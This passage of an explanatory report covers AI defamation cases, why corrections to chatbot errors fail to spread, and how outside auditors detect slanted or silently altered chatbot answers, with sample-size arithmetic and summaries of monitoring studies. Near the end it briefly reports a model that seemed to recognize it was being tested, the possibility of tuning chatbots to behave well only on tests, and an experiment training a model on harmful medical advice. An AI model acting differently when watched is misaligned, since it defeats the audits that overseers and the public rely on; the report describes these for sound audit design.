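Public figures in the United States must also prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google after its Bard chatbot allegedly linked him to sexual assault and a white supremacist. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the case go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck claims that Google deliberately biased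 the model against him, and says the chatbot's own output included this claim. The judge called the theory "sensational" but declined to dismiss it before Google had handed over any evidence. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) examines this theory as a way of proving malice.

A model's statements about its developers' intentions are weak evidence, because the model has no record of those intentions and can invent a confession as easily as it can invent a crime. Google's internal records would be much better evidence, and the ruling may let Starbuck obtain them.

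### Why corrections fail to spread

Even a successful complaint usually corrects only one company's current product. Someone whom ChatGPT and Gemini both describe wrongly has to complain to OpenAI and Google separately. *One for All* (2025) proposes a way to update the same fact in several models, but nobody outside the companies has access to all of the commercial ones. The error also stays in every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

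Copies of the original text cause the same problem. After Wikipedia removed the false claims about Seigenthaler, they stayed on Answers.com and Reference.com for another three weeks. Today Common Crawl might keep both versions, and a model trained on it could learn the error as well as the correction.

Even when a journal publicly marks a paper as retracted, the articles that already cite it stay as they were, and new ones often cite it without mentioning the retraction. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider found in 2021 that only 5.4% of post-retraction citations in biomedicine acknowledged the retraction. A model trained on those articles learns mostly from text that treats the paper as sound.

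Mike Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised serious concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. In another 2025 study, researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Both models date from 2024. A newer chatbot that searches the web might find the retraction notice, but only if its search turns up the journal's page and not an old copy of the paper.

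Corrections also rarely reach people who have already read the error. The Soviet publisher could write to subscribers about the Beria pages because it had their addresses. A chatbot company could in principle search its users' saved conversations for a false claim and notify those who received it, but many people would object to having their chats searched.

### What an errata page would need

Newspapers and journals publish lists of corrections, and a chatbot company could do the same alongside its change log. Each entry would need more than the right answer:

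- the false claim, and a source for the correction
- the products, model versions and languages in which the company found it
- the date of the report, the date of the fix, and the remedy used
- who asked for the change, such as the person concerned, a company, a court or a government
- the results of asking the question again, in different wordings, after the fix and after each new model

The last item needs many repetitions, because a chatbot may give a false answer only occasionally. If a claim appears with probability *p*, the chance that it doesn't turn up in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A company that asks 300 times and never sees the claim can therefore be fairly confident that it appears in less than 1% of answers. If a million people ask the question, that could still mean almost 10,000 wrong answers.

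A public entry naming Holmen would repeat the accusation to people who had never heard it. The company could instead publish only "false murder accusation against a private person" and give Holmen the full record.

An errata page would also need safeguards against requests to remove true statements. Companies that receive thousands of complaints can't investigate each one thoroughly, and blocking a detail is cheaper than defending it in court. Grok changed its answer about Savage partly because of Savage's own denial, which a dishonest politician could also supply. OpenAI's filter for details about public figures is reasonable for a home address, but it could also hide a fraud conviction. The Canadian regulators' summary doesn't list the details the filter hides or explain who chooses them.

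People with more influence can also get more than a correction. Starbuck, an activist, sued Meta in 2025 over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled within months and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. His complaint was legitimate, but the settlement gave him a say in how a model handles subjects unrelated to the false claim.

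Google's search engine already deals with some of these problems. Since a 2014 court ruling, Europeans have been able to ask Google to remove certain results from searches for their names, and Google can refuse if the public has an interest in them. On searches for people's names in Europe, Google often adds a notice that it may have removed some results. The notice doesn't identify what is missing, but readers can see that they may need to look elsewhere, while a chatbot with a hidden filter gives them no such warning.

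## Detecting slanted or altered answers from outside

Libraries don't keep earlier versions of a chatbot as they do old editions of an encyclopedia, so anyone who wants to catch a silent revision has to record the chatbot's answers before the change happens. An auditor can do this by saving its answers to a list of questions and asking the same questions again later.

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous auditing because a one-time audit describes only the system the company was running that week. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that nothing in an old audit result shows it is out of date.

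### How an audit works

1. The auditor writes a fixed list of questions. Most cover subjects that a government or a company's owner might care about, and some are dull ones, such as the rules of badminton, for comparison.
2. They ask each question many times, always in a new conversation with memory turned off, because any single answer may be a fluke. Metaxa and Engler's preliminary work suggests 15 to 25 repeats.
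3. They score every answer against a checklist written in advance. For the Bengal famine, it might ask whether the answer gives a death toll under two million and whether it mentions the wartime government.
4. They save the full text of each answer with the question, date, product, settings, language and country.
5. They repeat all this on a schedule, with the same wording, and compare the scores.

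The checklist should record what answers mention as well as whether they are accurate. An answer can leave out the wartime government and still contain only true sentences, just as the sentence on sanctions was still true after Ruwiki's editors shortened it.

Comparing chatbots from several companies helps show why an answer changed. If, in the same month, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all change the death toll they give for an event, the cause is probably newly published historical research. If only one does, its company more likely caused the change.

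An auditor can compare a model's answers across languages without any earlier records. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political disputes with various ways of prompting. The models' stances stayed stable in 118 of the 216 cases, and changing the language shifted them more than any other method. Differences between languages may come from the training text, so they don't prove tampering, but they can help an auditor decide which answers to investigate.

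*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals by language models. About every two weeks, it prompts OpenAI's models and DeepSeek to repeat text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and counts how often they refuse. The researchers used a fixed version of each page so that later edits to Wikipedia couldn't affect the results. They gave DeepSeek the same pages in English and in machine-translated Chinese, because Chinese Wikipedia's own articles would have had different content. Anyone can look up the results by date on a website.

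AI Watchman detected unannounced changes. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing more pages related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 refused more pages on abortion medication while the Texas legislature was passing a bill on the subject, and its refusals returned to their earlier level a week later.

These are leads for a reporter but weak evidence of a policy. The models refused only 1.2% to 3.9% of pages overall, and an average category has about 60 pages, so a few extra refusals look like a surge. The researchers also changed their procedure on August 15, when they began shortening and retrying pages that a model had refused as too long, though that should have lowered the number of refusals.

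### How many answers an auditor needs

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers blame the famine on the weather alone, and an auditor wants to notice if that share rises to 15%. The number of answers needed on each date is about

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares before and after. The 1.96 means that the test will report a change 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of noticing a real change of this size. For a rise from 5% to 15%,

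*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 ≈ 138.

An auditor needs about 2,200 answers per date to notice a rise in slanted answers from 5% to 7%. With 25 repeats, an auditor can reliably notice only a jump from 5% to about a third. A company that wanted to avoid notice could therefore shift its model's answers a little at a time.

An auditor can pool related questions to find smaller shifts. A hundred questions about wartime famines, asked 25 times each, give 2,500 answers, which might show that answers on the whole subject have shifted without showing which changed most. The answers aren't fully independent, though, because a model that gets one wording of a question wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks each question in six wordings but counts the six as one unit in the statistics.

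Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The test should find no difference, so any difference it finds is noise. Someone auditing a chatbot can come close to this by asking every question twice on the same day.

An auditor who tests 1,000 questions at the 5% level will get about 50 false alarms if the company has changed nothing. The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% by 1,000, which raises the number of answers needed per question from 138 to about 420. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how GPT-4.1's responses shifted over four weeks of conversations, uses a less strict correction called Benjamini–Hochberg. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged results, so with a 5% limit, about 2 of every 40 flagged questions might be false alarms.

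The auditor can also look for changes in half of the answers and check them in the other half. Only two or three of the 50 false alarms would show up again. They have to set aside half of the answers from every date, because they can't go back and collect more of last month's.

### What studies of changing answers have found

In the best-known study of this kind, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

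Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that every number in Chen's first test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was checking. When Chen's team added numbers that weren't prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-4's behavior had changed, but the first test couldn't show that its ability had. A list of questions about a government would have the same flaw if every accurate answer was unflattering, because a model that criticized everything would get full marks.

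When the team asked the same version of a model the same question again, the answers disagreed 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. Kaplan calls this measurement the closest published counterpart of the null test.

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. They separated questions whose answers should depend on the news from those whose answers shouldn't. Eight of the models had no internet access, so a lasting change in their answers was unlikely to come from the news.

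Cen's team found both gradual drift and sudden steps in the models' answers. A step in GPT-4o's answers on October 2 coincided with an update to the model. Another step, on September 3, affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini, and the team could not explain it. When rival companies' models shift on the same day, an auditor should also suspect their own software. Cen's team switched to a different version of Perplexity's model on September 3, so they may have changed something else too.

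The study produced over 16 million answers, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. It cost about $33,000, plus $11,000 in free credits from OpenAI and Google, which comes to roughly 0.3 cents per short answer. At that price, asking one model 1,000 questions 138 times each, in one language and on one date, would cost about $400. A newspaper could afford to do that every month, but not for dozens of models and languages.

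For *Changing Tunes* (2026), Bruno Nogueira and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged, often when a company released a new version.

Cen's team reached most of the models through the developer interface, but most people use the chat window, where the company adds its own prompt and tools. Vasilyev used ordinary chat windows for *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026). Twice a day for 30 days from September 13, 2026, five set-ups of Mistral, Gemini and Claude scored 40 actions by recent US presidents for their long-term effect on the country, on a scale from −5 to +5.

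Two answers from the same set-up on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, while answers from different companies' chatbots differed by 0.67 to 0.88. For all but Mistral, switching to another company's chatbot changed a score more than waiting 25 days did. The study also found three changes in the services:

- Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chat on September 27. The main visible sign was a renamed option, but the comments became three to four times longer, the scores became milder and the chatbot became less confident.
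- On six days Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its training data instead of January. On those days its comments were 16% longer and it rated proposed reforms as less contested.
- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. At one setting, the share of actions it scored as zero rose from 2.5% to 14%. Nothing in the chat window showed a change.

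To check that the Sonnet result wasn't luck, Vasilyev compared the six days with every other way of choosing six days out of 29, which is 475,020 combinations. Fewer than one in 10,000 gave as large a gap in comment length. Vasilyev chose the five Opus days after seeing the data, which makes chance patterns look meaningful, so for Opus Vasilyev instead compared all days before the release with all days after it. Eleven of 12 measures still differed.

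Vasilyev doesn't know what caused the Opus episode, and Anthropic's published system prompt didn't change that month. An audit can show that answers changed and when, but usually not who changed them or why.

### Tests of political balance

Comparing answers from different dates can't reveal a slant that was there from the start. For that, an auditor needs a standard to measure answers against, and two companies each published one in late 2025.

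OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an equally charged conservative one. GPT-5 then scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower, meaning less biased, than the models before them. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

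OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. The estimate covers all answers, including recipes and computer code, so it doesn't measure how often answers about politics are slanted. Even 0.01% of a billion answers is 100,000. The company also left web search out of the test, though search determines which sources the model sees.

In the Ars Technica article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, Edwards (2025) objected that OpenAI never defines what it means by bias. Instead, the company scores answers for five faults that mostly concern how ChatGPT talks to the user, so an answer that gave a wrong death toll in an even tone would score well.

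Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests instead. The model gets the same task from two opposing sides, such as an essay for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans', and a grader checks whether it put the same effort into both. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. With 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, the results for even-handedness were:

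| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic's grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the table. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, and Claude's included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. GPT-5's score may therefore understate how balanced ChatGPT was. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-ups differed and published the questions and grading instructions so that others could rerun the test. Eleven days later, it found an error in another of its figures and added a dated note with the old and new numbers.

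Both companies focused on US politics. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's grading method to several languages and found that a model's neutrality varies with the language of the question.

### What "neutral" is measured against

Independent researchers have used other standards, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Many early studies gave models the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian one. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave the quiz to eight open models in 14 languages, varying the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. Most models came out left-wing and libertarian on average, but the wording, language and answer format strongly influenced their scores, so a single score depends a good deal on the researcher's choices.

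In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) had models vote on issues that real parliaments had voted on and compared the results with each party's record. This ties the measurement to real decisions, but it can show only which party a model resembles, not how a neutral model would vote.

Another approach is to ask the public. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Because members of both parties perceived it, the finding is harder to dismiss as partisan complaint. But people can also judge an accurate answer to be slanted because they dislike what it says.

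Balance and accuracy can also conflict. A model that wrote equally good essays for and against the false claim that vaccines cause autism would get a perfect score for even-handedness. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to be truthful gave them a left-leaning bias, and they doubt that neutrality always serves the public. Critics of left-wing bias would reply that someone has to decide what counts as truthful in that training, and that person's politics matter. Wikipedia's editors have the same argument over which sources are reliable.

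An auditor looking for silent revisions can avoid much of this. If the share of answers about the famine that mention the wartime government falls from 80% to 30% in a week, something has changed, and people who disagree about the famine can still agree on the count.

### Using a model as judge

No team of volunteers can read 138,000 answers, so auditors usually have another model score them. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having two other models score some of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs of answers and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

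When models agree, they may only share the same habits, since companies train them on much the same text. They can also disagree widely, as the models used as judges did in Vlahos and colleagues' audit of Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Claude rated 55.1% of the articles in that audit as biased in the politician's favor, so an auditor who used only Claude would have reported that both encyclopedias favor politicians in most articles.

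Judges' mistakes also make real changes harder to detect. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the answers that blame the weather alone and wrongly reports the claim in 5% of the others. A rise from 5% to 15% then looks like a rise from about 9% to 18%, and the auditor needs about 250 answers per date instead of 138. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the model being tested rather than the judge, so asking more questions helped more than finding a better judge.

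As Kaplan argues, a judge's biases largely cancel out in a comparison between dates, as long as they stay the same and the judge can detect the kind of change that occurred. To use the same judge for every date, an auditor can choose a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy, or rescore all the saved answers whenever the judge is replaced. People should also check a sample without knowing which date or company each answer came from.

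### Archives of chatbot answers

Later researchers can use saved answers to check for things the first auditor didn't think of. Cen's team and Vasilyev both published their full sets of answers. The Internet Archive, the nonprofit that runs the Wayback Machine, has started a broader collection. In November 2025 Slashdot's *The Internet Archive Now Captures AI-Generated Content, Including Google's AI Overviews* quoted a CNN report that the Archive's staff were writing hundreds of questions a day based on the news and recording the answers.

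*Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)* (Graham, 2026) describes the Internet Archive's project to question many chatbots around the world on a schedule and save the conversations, including follow-up questions, in the Wayback Machine. Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, called the project a work in progress in July 2026.

Saving one answer per day can prove that a chatbot gave that answer, which may be enough for a reporter or a court. But it can't show whether 5% or 95% of users got the same answer. An archive of fewer questions, each asked many times, would be more useful for finding unannounced revisions.

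Auditors also need to show that they haven't altered their own records, since a company they accuse will ask. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models treat countries in conflicts, stored the models' answers in append-only files with SHA-256 hashes, a technique that could also protect a company's change log. It also planned two of its analyses before collecting the data, which stops researchers from choosing the most dramatic comparison afterward.

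### What an audit can miss

Auditors use accounts with no history, which most regular users don't have. In 2024 ChatGPT began storing facts about its users, and its main rivals followed. Cen and colleagues showed that very little information can change an answer. When asked about healthcare as a political issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed Republican priorities first for a user who began "I am a Republican" and Democratic priorities first for one who began "I am a Democrat". A study reported by Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian news service, calls models "ideological chameleons" for this reason. Auditors can invent users with different histories, but they can't cover everyone. Volunteers could donate their real conversations, though they would give up some privacy.

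A company could also make its chatbot behave well only on the test. Kaplan cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested. Reference questions are less prone to this problem, since an auditor who asks when the Suez Canal opened looks like any other user. But if the auditor publishes the questions, a company can train its model on them. An auditor could keep some questions secret, publish a hash of them, and release them a year later so that others can check the work.

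An audit's results can also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning switched off they worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. An audit run only with reasoning on would have missed the worse answers that people would have received with it off.

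Companies' terms of use often restrict automated questioning, which can make audits difficult. Cen's team left out consumer chatbots partly because of limits on how many questions a user could ask. Social media companies have taken legal action against researchers, and Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect people who audit chatbots in the public interest.

Comparing answers from different companies' models can't reveal a mistake they all make. All five of Vasilyev's set-ups ranked the last four US administrations in the same order: Obama, Biden, Trump's first term, Trump's second. Vasilyev warns that models trained on similar data may share errors, and three of the five were versions of Claude. Comparing the three editions of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia wouldn't have shown that Trotsky was missing either. Readers needed the Granat encyclopedia, written by other people, to see the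 omission.
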